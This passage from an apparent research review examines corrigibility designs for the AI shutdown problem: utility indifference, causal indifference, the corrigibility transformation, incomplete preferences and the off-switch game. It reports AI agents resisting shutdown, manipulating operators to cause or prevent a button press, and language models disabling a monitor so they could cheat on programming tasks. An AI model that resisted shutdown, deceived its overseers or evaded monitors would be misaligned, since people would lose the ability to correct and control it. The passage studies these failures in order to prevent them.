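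Some evidence fits the idea that agents resist in order to finish their work. Depending on the dataset, 12% to 26% of non-compliant responses cited the task's importance as the reason. Some models carried on even after confirming that the request was genuine. In all three datasets, compliance was highest when the agent was asked to stop because the task had been cancelled, which left it nothing to protect. However, a model that just follows the latest description of its job would behave the same way. The stated reasons may also not be the real ones, and about half of the non-compliant responses on the programming tasks gave no reason.

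Both experiments examine what models do with a goal they have just been given. They can show whether having a task leads a model to resist interruption, which is one step in the argument for instrumental convergence. They do not test whether most goals that training might produce lead to resistance, because neither experiment varied those goals. Biyani and colleagues also note that they measured responses to a request, not attempts to prevent one, so an agent that talked its operator out of ever pressing the switch would get a perfect score.

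Researchers could test this directly by training many small agents with the same method, shuffling the rewards between them, and varying the number of outcomes they can reach by avoiding shutdown. With one, three and nine such outcomes, optimal agents would avoid shutdown about 50%, 75% and 90% of the time, as would agents that choose softly among all the outcomes. Agents that choose softly between the two first actions, with uniform rewards and T = 1, would do so only 50%, 56% and 60% of the time. Researchers could then repeat the test without shuffling, using rewards that developers might choose, to see how much of the effect remains.

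## Does utility indifference work if the balance is slightly off?

Power-seeking theorems describe agents whose goals nobody designed with shutdown in mind. Designers could instead choose a goal under which the agent loses no utility by being shut down. Utility indifference does this by giving the agent exactly as much utility as shutdown would take away. Unlike safe interruptibility, which changes how the agent learns, this method changes what it values.

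Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined an AI whose goals nobody fully understands and a guard who can blow it up. A clever AI would first take control of the explosives or the guard. Armstrong's remedy makes the explosion depend on a random event, such as a quantum measurement, and rescales the AI's utility so that worlds where the event sets off the explosives are worth as much, on average, as worlds with the same history where it doesn't. The AI then gains nothing by interfering with the explosives. Its designers must be able to edit its utility function, but they don't have to understand it.

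A human operator is less convenient than a quantum event because the agent's actions can influence the operator's decision. To study this, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues built a three-step model in *Corrigibility* (2015). The agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. If they don't press the button, the agent receives its normal task utility, U_N. If they do, it receives U_S, which rewards shutting down.

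"Corrigibility" sets five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when the button is pressed, have no incentive to prevent a press, have no incentive to cause one, build only agents that also obey shutdown, and otherwise pursue its task as usual.

### A payoff that is too low or too high

Let c be the utility the agent gets for shutting down after its button is pressed. Soares and colleagues prove in their first theorem that, for any action that makes a press less likely but worsens task performance, the agent prefers that action to behaving normally if c is low enough. They prove in their second theorem that if c is high enough, the agent will accept worse task performance to make a press more likely. They point out that this second result could be very dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might do something harmful to get people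 to press it.

Suppose the agent's default action is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, and the chance of a press is 0.5. Two manipulative actions each reduce the value of the task by x. One lowers the chance of a press to 0.1, and the other raises it to 0.9. The expected utilities are:

- default: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c
- discourage a press: 0.9 × (10 − x) + 0.1c
- encourage a press: 0.1 × (10 − x) + 0.9c

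The default is at least as good as both alternatives when c lies between 10 − 2.25x and 10 + 0.25x. If x is 1, any c from 7.75 to 10.25 works. If x is zero, only c = 10 works, and even then the agent has no reason to prefer the default. Soares and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a value close to the exact balance may be enough if manipulation takes a lot of resources, but that it has to get closer as manipulation takes fewer.

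The band is lopsided because the agent loses x only if nobody presses the button. An agent that encourages a press will usually avoid this loss, and one that could make a press certain would always avoid it. Any c above 10 would then make it worthwhile to ensure a press, however large x was.

### Letting the agent calculate its compensation

A fixed payoff can also become outdated. If the agent wins a lottery and its task is suddenly worth 1,000, a payoff of 10 is 990 too low. Soares and colleagues therefore replace the fixed payoff with a correcting term that depends on the agent's first action, a:

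f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

Let v(a) be the expected task utility of action a if nobody presses the button. After a press, the agent receives U_S + f(a), where f(a) is v(a) minus the U_S the agent expected to get after a press. The agent therefore expects v(a) whether or not somebody presses the button, so it chooses the action with the highest v(a) and will not accept a lower v(a) to change the chance of a press.

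Now suppose f is wrong by a constant amount e. If p(a) is the chance of a press after action a, the expected utility becomes

(1 − p(a)) × v(a) + p(a) × (v(a) + e) = v(a) + e × p(a).

Changing the chance of a press by 0.4 is worth 0.4 times the error to the agent, so its incentive to manipulate its programmers is proportional to the error. The agent manipulates them if this incentive exceeds x.

| Cost of manipulation, x | Safe values of a fixed payoff c | Safe errors e in the correcting term |
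|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.75 to 10.25 | −2.5 to 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 9.775 to 10.025 | −0.25 to 0.25 |
| 0 | 10 only | 0 only |

The correcting term tolerates larger errors because it makes the agent lose utility by manipulating in both cases. Since no action can change a probability by more than 1, a constant error does no harm if it is smaller than the smallest loss any manipulation would involve. That loss will probably shrink as agents become more capable. A weak system may need hours of work to manipulate its operator, while a strong one may need only a single well-chosen sentence. A tolerance measured on the weak system would then be far too large for the strong one.

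The error may also vary between actions. If it never exceeds ε in either direction, the agent will give up at most 2ε of task value, which is still a reasonable guarantee. But the agent compares every action it can think of, so it will tend to find the ones where the formula overcompensates it. Checking f on a few typical actions would not reveal those errors.

### Failures under a perfect balance

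Exact compensation causes two further problems. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery. Including a stop function would reduce the value of its task from 10 to 9.99. Without the function, the machinery would keep running after a shutdown, lowering U_S from 0 to −1,000,000.

| | Stop function | No stop function |
|---|---|---|
| Task value without a press | 9.99 | 10 |
| U_S after a press | 0 | −1,000,000 |
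| Correcting term f | 9.99 | 1,000,010 |
| Total after a press | 9.99 | 10 |

The agent leaves the function out. The correcting term compensates it for all the damage the machinery would do, so it won't give up even 0.01 in task utility to prevent that damage. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will accept any loss under U_S, however large, for any gain in task utility, however small. The same reasoning applies when the agent rewrites its own code.

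In their other example, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it comes up heads and 0 if it comes up tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. But the agent can also build an arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin comes up tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin comes up heads, so the expected task utility given no press is 10. The correcting term makes the case with a press worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. In a richer setting, an agent might take wild gambles and arrange for its own shutdown whenever they fail.

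A small error in the balance does not remove this incentive. If only the arm ever presses the button, building it is worth 10 + 0.5e, so the agent builds the arm rather than just watching unless e is below −10. With an error that large, the agent in the earlier example would give up as many as 4 of its 10 units to lower the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.1.

Armstrong's version compares worlds that share a history up to the random event. He noticed that if the agent can tell in advance which way the event will go, there are no worlds with the other outcome left to compare, and the formula divides zero by zero. This is one reason he preferred a quantum event, which is much harder to predict than an operator who reacts to what the agent does.

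This problem can also affect other formulas. Suppose an agent can work quietly, which makes the chance of a button press 10%, or alarmingly, which makes it 90%. It can also bet 1 unit of utility on whether the button will be pressed, with a fee of 0.1 units for betting on the more likely outcome.

| Option | If pressed | If not pressed | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, bet on a press | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
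| Quiet, bet on no press | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Alarming, bet on a press | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| Alarming, bet on no press | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

A sensible agent that has settled on a way of working takes the bet with the higher expected utility, so it prefers the second option to the first and the third to the fourth. An agent that won't sacrifice anything to influence the button prefers any option that is better both with and without a press, so it prefers the first option to the third and the fourth to the second. Together these preferences form a cycle, so no agent with coherent preferences can satisfy both principles in every situation. A design that guarantees indifference therefore has to accept some bad bets. For example, Soares and colleagues' agent will risk a million units to win one by betting that nobody will press its button.

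Soares and colleagues thought that a different kind of conditional reasoning might stop the agent from managing the news, but that the machinery problem would be harder to fix. They also raised the possibility of abandoning utility maximization, and one later proposal uses incomplete preferences.

### A car factory

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, kept the correcting term and tried to repair it. His simulated agent runs a car factory and earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After people press a button, it loses 2 for each petrol car instead. It can give up a tenth of its output to lobby for an earlier or later press. Holtman first tried to balance the rewards by hand, by changing what the agent earns for each electric car after the press. At 1.5 the agent lobbied for a delay, at 2 it did not lobby, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press.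 Because lobbying always reduces output, there must be some range around 2 where the agent does not lobby, but it extends less than 0.5 in either direction.

He then had the agent calculate its compensation at the moment of the press, and the lobbying stopped. When he reduced the compensation to 90% of the correct amount, some lobbying returned. But undercompensation also had a benefit, because when the agent built a second assembly line, it chose one that it could stop. The exactly compensated agent was indifferent between a line it could stop and one it couldn't.

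In the machinery example, if f is only 90% of its proper size, a tenth of the million-unit loss remains, and the agent will give up 0.01 to avoid it. A constant error would not create this incentive, because f would still cancel the whole loss. Designers who want the agent to care about what happens after a shutdown therefore have to accept some incentive to influence the button, unless they add something else to the utility function.

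Holtman added a large penalty for being in any state where a shutdown would go badly. The penalty doesn't depend on when people press the button, so it gives the agent no reason to lobby. With the penalty, the agent built the stoppable assembly line and left the button alone. But the penalty covers only what U_S measures. Holtman's U_S counts finished petrol cars, so the penalty would not discourage the agent from building an unstoppable subagent that makes only engines.

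Holtman also attributes part of the earlier negative result to an idealization. Soares and colleagues placed the agent's utility function outside the world, where nothing could alter it, so the agent had no reason to protect it. Holtman's agent keeps its reward function inside the world and has an incentive to preserve the part that governs shutdown. This helps with self-modification, but it can't be the whole explanation, because his agent still didn't care about the assembly line without the penalty.

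Holtman's proof requires the agent to be able to keep its reward function intact, and to choose to do so. In one simulation, an intruder offered the agent extra petrol cars if it deleted its correcting term. The agent refused 4 cars but accepted 6, then started lobbying. The design also requires interference with the button to have a downside. The agent left the button alone when pressing or disabling it reduced production in that step by 1%, was indifferent when interference had no effect on production, and interfered when doing so raised production by 1%. Exact compensation therefore leaves no margin if tampering helps with the task.

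### Cutting the link to the button

Even an agent that doesn't care about the button may influence the person who presses it. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, prove in Proposition 16 that, with a suitable penalty for failing to shut down, utility indifference produces an agent that obeys the shutdown requests it receives and benefits the human, if four conditions hold:

1. If the agent pursues its task as though no request will come, the human still requests shutdown whenever continuing would be worse for them. Carey and Everitt call such a human vigilant.
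2. The agent is still able to shut down afterwards, along with any subagents.
3. Whatever the agent does, there is some chance of each instruction.
4. Shutting down never leaves the human worse off than a neutral baseline.

The second condition assumes that the machinery problem doesn't arise. The first condition is critical, but nothing in the agent's utility function ensures that it holds. For example, a chatbot that maximizes conversation time might flatter its users because flattery prolongs conversations. If flattered users stop noticing that the chatbot is bad for them, they are no longer vigilant, even though the chatbot was not trying to prevent a shutdown.

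Carey and Everitt also analyse causal indifference, a proposal by Jessica Taylor. The agent evaluates each plan once as if someone had intervened to press the shutdown button and once as if someone had intervened to keep it unpressed, then adds the two results. The payoffs don't need to balance, because an error of e in the payoff for shutdown adds e to every plan's score and so can't change which plan is best.

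Causal indifference also handles both of the earlier failures. Forcing the button to stay unpressed doesn't change how the coin lands, so using the arm is worth no more than watching. In the machinery example, the plan with a stop function scores 9.99 + 0, and the plan without one scores 10 − 1,000,000. The designers only need to make the penalty for a failed shutdown large enough, and a larger penalty than necessary doesn't give the agent a reason to cause or prevent a press.

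The forcing is essential because an agent that learns from the button's state can manipulate what it learns. *Utility indifference*, an article in Arbital's online encyclopedia of alignment theory, describes an agent that treats the chance of a press as fixed at 25% but still learns from whether a press happens. If an asteroid was 99% likely to hit Earth, this agent would commit to pressing the button if and only if it hit, and would then evaluate the case without a press as though the asteroid had missed. Causal indifference avoids this, but the article suggests that an agent that ignores real correlations with the button might reason badly about the actual world. Carey and Everitt's guarantee for causal indifference also assumes that indifference keeps the human vigilant, but the agent has no incentive to keep people well informed.

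### A free way to refuse

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) first lets the agent refuse any shutdown or change of goal without giving anything up, so it has no reason to sacrifice anything to prevent one in some other way. Hudson then rewards each action according to how well it would have served the original goal if the agent had refused, plus a small bonus δ for accepting. The agent receives this reward before it carries out the action and cares about nothing later, so it has no reason to protect its goal from future changes.

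Suppose a robot that refuses every shutdown would earn 10 by going straight to its target, or 9 by making a detour to disable the shutdown signal. If accepting shutdown earns a bonus of δ = 0.1, then going straight and accepting earns 10.1, going straight and refusing earns 10, and the detour earns at most 9.1. Going straight and accepting is the best option for any positive δ, so δ doesn't need to be set exactly.

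An error that is the same for every prediction cancels out here too. But if the robot overestimates the value of the detour relative to the direct route by more than 1, it will take the detour. The tolerance again depends on how much utility the robot loses by preventing a shutdown. Hudson acknowledges that the method doesn't strictly discourage the robot from preventing updates when it loses no utility by doing so, and advises designers to make sure that interfering with the channel always reduces the robot's utility.

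The critical assumptions are that the agent cares only about its immediate reward and that it can predict what would happen if it refused. To learn this, it must sometimes be able to refuse during training. An extension to subagents also assumes a known list of actions that create agents that would resist correction.

Hudson tested the method on small simulated robots that had to learn their predictions. In the shutdown task, the transformed goal usually produced the intended behaviour, and the alternatives almost never did. Hudson also gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it detected cheating. The models disabled the monitor 73% of the time when they knew they could, but only 1% of the time when the prompt described the transformed goal, although they cheated about as often in both cases.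 The robot experiment is better evidence for the theory, because a prompt that describes a goal of accepting shutdown comes close to telling the model what to do. The language model result may mostly show that the models follow instructions.

### Safety terms in order of priority

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, rewards the agent for deferring to people instead of making it indifferent. The agent's utility is a weighted sum of five terms: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh violating a safety term. Widening the gaps between them doesn't change the order of priority, so this design doesn't need an exact balance either.

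Nayebi also proves a version for agents with imperfect utility functions and imperfect planning. In a single round, the probability that the agent acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or does something irreversible is at most C × (planning error + 4 × model error), where C depends on the gaps between the weights.

For example, suppose the weights are 20, 10, 8, 4 and 1, task utility ranges from −1 to 1, and every irreversible act incurs the full penalty. The three safety margins in the theorem are then 18, 10 and 2, and C is 1/18 + 1/10 + 1/2, or about 0.66. If both errors are 0.01, the probability of a violation is at most 3.3%. If the model error is 0.5, the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

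This is the kind of result that utility indifference lacked, but it depends on how error is measured. The abstract refers to mean-squared error in the learned terms, but the theorem requires a bound on the largest error in any possible history. Suppose the learned utility is 10 too high in one of a million equally likely histories and correct in the rest. Its mean-squared error is only 0.0001, but its largest error is 10, so the theorem guarantees nothing. A capable planner might seek out that one history because the error makes it look good.

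Soares and colleagues had raised a similar objection to penalties for deception. They thought such penalties would push an agent to look for forms of manipulation that the definition of deception missed. Nayebi accepts that learning accurate safety terms from data is the main remaining problem.

The theorem for many rounds needs an even stronger assumption. Let γ be the value the agent places on a reward in the next round relative to the same reward now. If γ is high, rewards in later rounds could outweigh a violation in the current round. To rule this out, Nayebi requires each safety margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by its largest possible utility.

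If the smallest margin is m, then by the definitions of the margins, the four safety weights are at least 2m, m, m and m. M is therefore greater than 5m, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/11. Holtman's simulated agents used a γ of 0.9.

The bound also weakens quickly as the number of rounds grows. With γ = 0.09, it contains a factor of about 136 for three rounds and 2.8 billion for ten. These are sufficient conditions, so a more patient agent might still behave safely, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

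## What changes if an agent's preferences are incomplete?

Most of the designs in the previous section adjust a utility function so that the agent is indifferent to being shut down. Another approach is to build an agent whose preferences no utility function can describe.

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern studied choices between lotteries over outcomes. They proved that an agent chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms:

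- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a coin toss between X and Z to one between Y and Z, and the same goes for any other odds.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

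People seem to violate completeness all the time. In his forum post *The shutdown problem*, Elliott Thornley gives the example of someone who can't rank a $60,000 job as an accountant against a $40,000 job as a clown, and still can't when the accounting salary rises to $61,000. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference, where any improvement breaks the tie. Someone who is indifferent between two envelopes with $3 in each will take whichever one gets an extra dollar.

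A single utility number per option cannot represent the gap. If A and B had different utilities, the person would prefer one of them, so their utilities must be equal. The same is true of A+ and B. But then A+ and A would also have equal utilities, although the person prefers A+. Two numbers per option can represent the gap. Suppose the jobs' scores for pay and fun are (60, 2) for A, (61, 2) for A+ and (40, 9) for B. The person prefers one job to another only if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one.

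Thornley defines preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it reliably chooses X, and has no preference if it sometimes chooses each. It has a preferential gap if it still chooses randomly between them when one gets slightly better.

### The money pump

Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued that capable AI systems will act like expected-utility maximizers because others could exploit any agent that doesn't. The standard demonstration is a money pump, a series of trades that an agent finds acceptable one by one but that leave it worse off:

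1. The agent holds A+, and a trader offers B in exchange. The agent has no preference, so it may accept.
2. The trader offers A in exchange for B. The agent again has no preference and may accept.
3. The agent now holds A, although it could have kept A+, which it prefers.

An agent that tosses a fair coin at each offer trades A+ for B and then B for A one time in four, which leaves it worse off. An agent that was indifferent between A+ and B would avoid this loss, because it would prefer B to A and refuse the second trade.

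Thornley replied in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) that the theorems people cite for this argument do not show that violating the axioms leads to exploitation. An agent with a gap in its preferences can follow the rule of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. If it has traded A+ for B, it refuses to trade B for A. The rule never forces it to act against a preference, because it has none between A and B. Sami Petersen worked out a formal rule of this type in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Philosophers have long discussed a stronger policy called resolute choice, where an agent picks a plan and sticks to it even if it would later prefer to deviate. Adam Bales also concluded in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) that the argument from exploitation to expected utility fails.

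In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson defends the argument on the grounds that a rational choice depends only on what can still happen, so an agent holding B should not care that it once held A+. This may be right about rationality, but it is weak as a prediction about machines. Developers can give a system a memory of its past trades, and training that penalizes losses would teach the system to use that memory.

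*Why Not Subagents?* (John Wentworth and David Lorell, 2023) makes a better argument for completeness, which is that agents with incomplete preferences will *want* to complete them. Suppose an agent scores every option on pay and fun, and accepts a trade only if it raises one score without lowering the other. It will get one of two offers, with equal probability. One adds 3 to pay and subtracts 1 from fun, and the other adds 3 to fun and subtracts 1 from pay. The agent would refuse either offer. But if it commits in advance to accept whichever one comes, it gains 1 on each score on average, so it prefers to commit. An agent that makes enough commitments like this ends up trading pay for fun at a fixed rate, as an agent with a single utility function would.

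This argument works only if the agent can bind itself and both scores can rise on average. It doesn't show that every gap will close, but it means that anyone who bases a safety proposal on gaps has to explain what happens when the agent plans ahead.

### Where completeness enters the shutdown theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, a journal article with the same main title as the post, proved three theorems about agents that can influence a shutdown button. The first is that an agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed to what it expects to happen when it is pressed. Completeness is not one of the theorem's six assumptions, but the theorem doesn't apply to an agent that lacks this preference.

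An agent with complete preferences will almost unavoidably prefer some short runs to long ones, or the reverse. Suppose an agent makes money, and compare one short run that ends in an early shutdown with 100 long runs in which it earns $1, $2 and so on up to $100. To be useful, the agent has to prefer long runs that earn more to long runs that earn less. If its preferences are complete and it has no preference between the short run and the $50 run, it must be indifferent between them. It then prefers the $51 run to the short run, and the short run to the $49 run. It can therefore be indifferent between the short run and at most one long run, so it has a preference in at least 99 of the 100 cases. Each preference can give it a reason to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button.

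According to the abstract of Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem*, the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to manipulate the shutdown button.

An agent with gaps in its ranking can avoid all 99 preferences. It can rank the long runs by money while leaving each one unranked against the short run.

### Preferences only between runs of the same length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes that an agent should have preferences between many trajectories of the same length, and none between trajectories of different lengths. A trajectory is everything that happens until the agent is shut down. Thornley calls this condition "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST).

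Thornley argues that such an agent need not choose at random between resisting shutdown and allowing it, because it can compare the two options at each possible trajectory length. He reasons that agents in the real world choose between lotteries, and that a competent agent never gives any possible length a probability of exactly zero, so both options offer some chance of every length.

Thornley's derivation also assumes that an agent with no preference between some outcomes will not give anything up to make one of them more likely. He illustrates this with an ice cream shop where a wheel decides which flavour you get. If you have no preference between the flavours, you would not pay the seller a dollar to bias the wheel. An agent that satisfies POST has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, so it will not give anything up to change the probabilities of those lengths. Thornley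 calls this result Neutrality.

In his example, an agent that wants paperclips can allow shutdown or spend one paperclip's worth of effort on resisting it:

| | Allow | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips if shut down early | 1 (90% likely) | 0 (10% likely) |
| Paperclips if shut down late | 3 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An expected-utility maximizer resists. A neutral agent allows shutdown, because allowing it yields more paperclips at either length.

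The off-switch agent in the opening section tampered with its switch whenever the expected gain from avoiding shutdown exceeded k, the loss from the tampering itself. For a neutral agent, any k above zero prevents tampering, however much is at stake, provided that tampering doesn't improve its results at any given length. If k is exactly zero, Neutrality gives the agent no reason to tamper or to refrain. Thornley argues that k is almost always positive, because resisting takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its goal. One exception would be a paperclip maker that builds its factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. He recommends several independent ways to shut an agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident.

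Neutrality doesn't settle the choice when one option is better at one length of time before shutdown and worse at another, so Thornley adds a few conditions and derives a stronger rule. The agent sums an option's expected utility across lengths, ignoring how likely each length is. It behaves like an expected-utility maximizer that is certain it can't affect when it will be shut down. Such an agent can still invest. If one option earns $1 now and another earns $3 later, the first scores 1 + 1 = 2 over the two lengths and the second scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent waits.

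This rule ranks every pair of lotteries that cover the same finite set of lengths. As Thornley points out, the agent's preferences are therefore complete over all the choices it should face in deployment. Its preferences have gaps only in the artificial choices it meets in training, from which it learns to ignore the probabilities of different lengths. In Thornley's own derivation, then, the gaps get filled as Wentworth and Lorell predicted, but in a way that still gives the agent no reason to sacrifice anything for a longer run.

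### Training agents to be neutral

To train such agents, Thornley and his collaborators put an agent in the same environment many times, erase its memory after each run, and lower its reward if it keeps choosing the same length. On run i, they multiply the reward by λ^(a − (i − 1)/k), where a is the number of times the agent has already chosen that run's length, k is now the number of available lengths, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. With two lengths and λ = 0.9, an agent that has chosen the long route on both of its first two runs gets 0.9 times the normal reward for choosing it again, and 1.11 times for switching. If the first 31 runs are all long, a 32nd long run earns 0.2 times the normal reward. The agent can't remember which route it took last, so it can't alternate, and its best policy is to choose at random.

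Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first tried this with simple agents in a single small grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others. The agents collected coins before a deadline, which they could postpone by pressing a button. The researchers measured usefulness as the share of available coins an agent collected, given the episode length it chose, and neutrality as how random that choice was, from 0 for a fixed choice to 1 for an even split.

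| Training algorithm and reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| PPO, neutrality reward | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| A2C, neutrality reward | 0.74 | 0.77 |

A neutrality of 0.75 is equivalent to choosing one length 79% of the time and the other 21%. The neutral agents were surprisingly more useful than the ordinary agents, although the ordinary agents did better on the training grids. The researchers suspect that choosing randomly kept the neutral agents from memorizing those grids.

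They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the task. In 1,000 new scenarios, it chose the best long option 436 times and the best short option 564 times. When they offered it a higher expected reward for influencing a human overseer, it did so 47% of the time, compared with 91% for a model with ordinary training. This is weak evidence for Neutrality, because a model that had only learned to choose at random would also score about 50%.

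A later version of *Towards shutdownable agents* reports a better test, with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The team trained both models on choices without uncertainty, then gave them 500 questions about lotteries. In each question, influencing the shutdown time raised the expected score but lowered the score at every length, as in the paperclip example. The average probability of influencing shutdown fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. Coin-tossing can't explain this, since Llama started below 50% and moved further from it. Before training, influencing shutdown was the most likely answer on more than half of the questions for both models, but this fell to almost none after training.

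However, a fully neutral agent would never choose to influence shutdown on these questions. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so improved the score at every length, so it may have learned to avoid anything to do with shutdown. The theory doesn't predict this, though an operator might welcome it. Both models are small, and they answered multiple-choice questions rather than carrying out long tasks in which they could resist shutdown.

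### Tiny probabilities and reckless choices

A neutral agent ignores probabilities that often matter. Hudson objects that it treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if survival were guaranteed. Suppose people have ordered a shutdown that has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, and the agent can earn $1 now or $3 afterwards. Waiting is worth $0.000003 on average, but the agent scores it 3 and scores taking the money now 2 ($1 if it is shut down plus $1 if it survives), so it waits. Thornley notes that designers can give some trajectory lengths less weight. But weights chosen during training don't automatically change when a shutdown order arrives.

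The same flaw can lead the agent to resist shutdown. Suppose that resisting loses the agent a paperclip, but that surviving after an attempt to resist would be a sign that it is powerful enough to make 10 paperclips. Allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4, and resisting scores 0 + 10 = 10, so the agent resists. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be an even better sign of power. The agent would therefore put almost no effort into resisting, which in his example raises its chance of survival by only 0.01 percentage points. His reply works if low-effort resistance is ineffective, which is less certain for an agent that can change its operator's mind with one sentence.

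Neutral agents can also be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 by working legally or $2 by stealing. It earns another $100 later if it is still running, which is 99% likely if it works and 1% likely if it steals. Working earns $100 on average and stealing earns $3. The neutral agent steals because, for either length of time it might run, stealing earns $1 more.

The forum post argues that any shutdownable agent will have this problem if it cares only about how much money it makes and when. Disabling the off switch can have the same payoffs as working, and getting on with the job can have the same payoffs as stealing, so such an agent would disable its switch if it would work instead of stealing. To distinguish the two cases, the agent has to care about something else, such as not breaking the law. Thornley proposes shutting down an agent that steals and retraining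 it to care about this. That is reasonable for mistakes that people notice and can reverse, but it doesn't help with harm done before the shutdown.

Thorstad thinks the loss of performance is too great. He compares a neutral agent to someone who refuses to pay taxes because, whether or not they go to jail, they will be richer if they haven't paid. This reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. If the long route in the coin grids is worth 1,000 and the short one 2, an ordinary agent collects 1,000, while a perfectly neutral one averages 501. Thornley answers the charge of bad reasoning by pointing out that the tax dodger prefers freedom to jail, whereas a neutral agent has no preference for a longer run. But the agent's owner may well prefer a longer run. The randomizing should stop once every option carries some chance of every length, but the theft example shows that ignoring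 those chances can lead to even larger losses.

Thorstad also doubts that agents need this protection, since a request to shut down is itself evidence that continuing would be harmful. Whether the training is worth its drawbacks therefore depends on how often agents without it would resist a clear request, which existing experiments cannot establish for future systems.

### Plans made in advance

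The argument that agents will want to bind themselves returns in a different form, because what a neutral agent wants can change when it receives news. Suppose an agent has earned $2 by the time it learns how a coin landed. After tails it will earn nothing more, and nobody will shut it down early. After heads it could earn another $3, but there is an 80% chance that people shut it down first. Before the toss, it can build a robot that will cut this chance to 20%.

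Without the robot, the agent expects $2 if shut down early and $2.50 if shut down late. With the robot, it still expects $2 if shut down early, but $3.33 if shut down late, because a larger share of late shutdowns then follow good news. The neutral agent therefore builds the robot if it costs less than about $0.42. If the agent waits until the coin has landed on heads, resisting no longer improves its prospects under either early or late shutdown, so it will not pay anything to resist.

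These choices violate independence, because whether the agent prefers to resist depends on whether the coin has landed. They also expose the agent to a new money pump. Suppose the robot costs $0.10 to build and another $0.10 to run after heads. The agent builds the robot, sees heads, and then pays someone $0.05 to dismantle it, which leaves the agent worse off than if it had never built the robot.

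An agent can escape this pump by foreseeing that it would dismantle the robot and so not building it, which is safe. It can also escape by sticking to its original plan, but then it resists shutdown. Resolute choice protects agents with gaps from the first money pump, but here it would undermine Thornley's proposal. The rule against choosing something worse than an option already turned down was harmless in the first case because the agent had no preference between A and B. But after heads the agent does have a preference, and keeping to the plan means acting against it.

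Thornley acknowledges that a neutral agent might want to bind itself or change its own preferences, but expects this to be rare. Building a robot to do this usually takes resources, and people can increase the amount needed. A neutral agent also won't use extra resources to keep its plans secret. If it can choose between a covert method and one that takes slightly fewer resources but makes immediate shutdown 99% likely, it chooses the second, and people can step in. This argument is persuasive for elaborate projects like building a robot, but less so for an agent that only needs to make a resolution and keep it, which may take almost no resources and leave nothing for anyone to notice.

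### Which results need completeness?

| Result | Needs completeness? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A single utility function describes the agent | Yes | The other three axioms as well |
| An agent that prefers to stay on will prevent a press (Thornley's first theorem) | No | His six assumptions, including no aversion to tampering |
| A useful agent must rank early shutdown against almost every longer run | Yes | Transitivity, and preferences between runs of equal length |
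| A neutral agent will not pay to avoid shutdown | No | No preference between lengths, and a cost to resisting at some length with no gain at any |

Cullen and colleagues' claim that the main theorems about shutdown incentives all assume complete preferences is too strong. Thornley's first theorem doesn't assume them, and neither does Turner and Tadepalli's result about retargetable agents, which even covers agents that choose at random.

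Giving up completeness also doesn't remove the bad bets that came with utility indifference. In the betting example from the previous section, suppose a press means early shutdown. A neutral agent that works quietly scores a bet on a press at 1 + 0 = 1 and a bet against a press at −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8, so it bets on a press even though the odds are nine to one against.

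## Does deference to humans survive imperfect Bayesian reasoning?

Utility indifference and incomplete preferences both aim to remove an agent's incentive to resist shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* instead gives the agent a reason to accept it. The robot's goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are, so the human's decision to switch it off is useful evidence about them.

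The robot has an action in mind and three options. It can act at once, which bypasses the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait, and the human then either allows the action or switches the robot off. Both receive the same payoff, but only the human knows what the action is worth. Suppose the robot thinks it is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4:

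- act at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- switch off: 0
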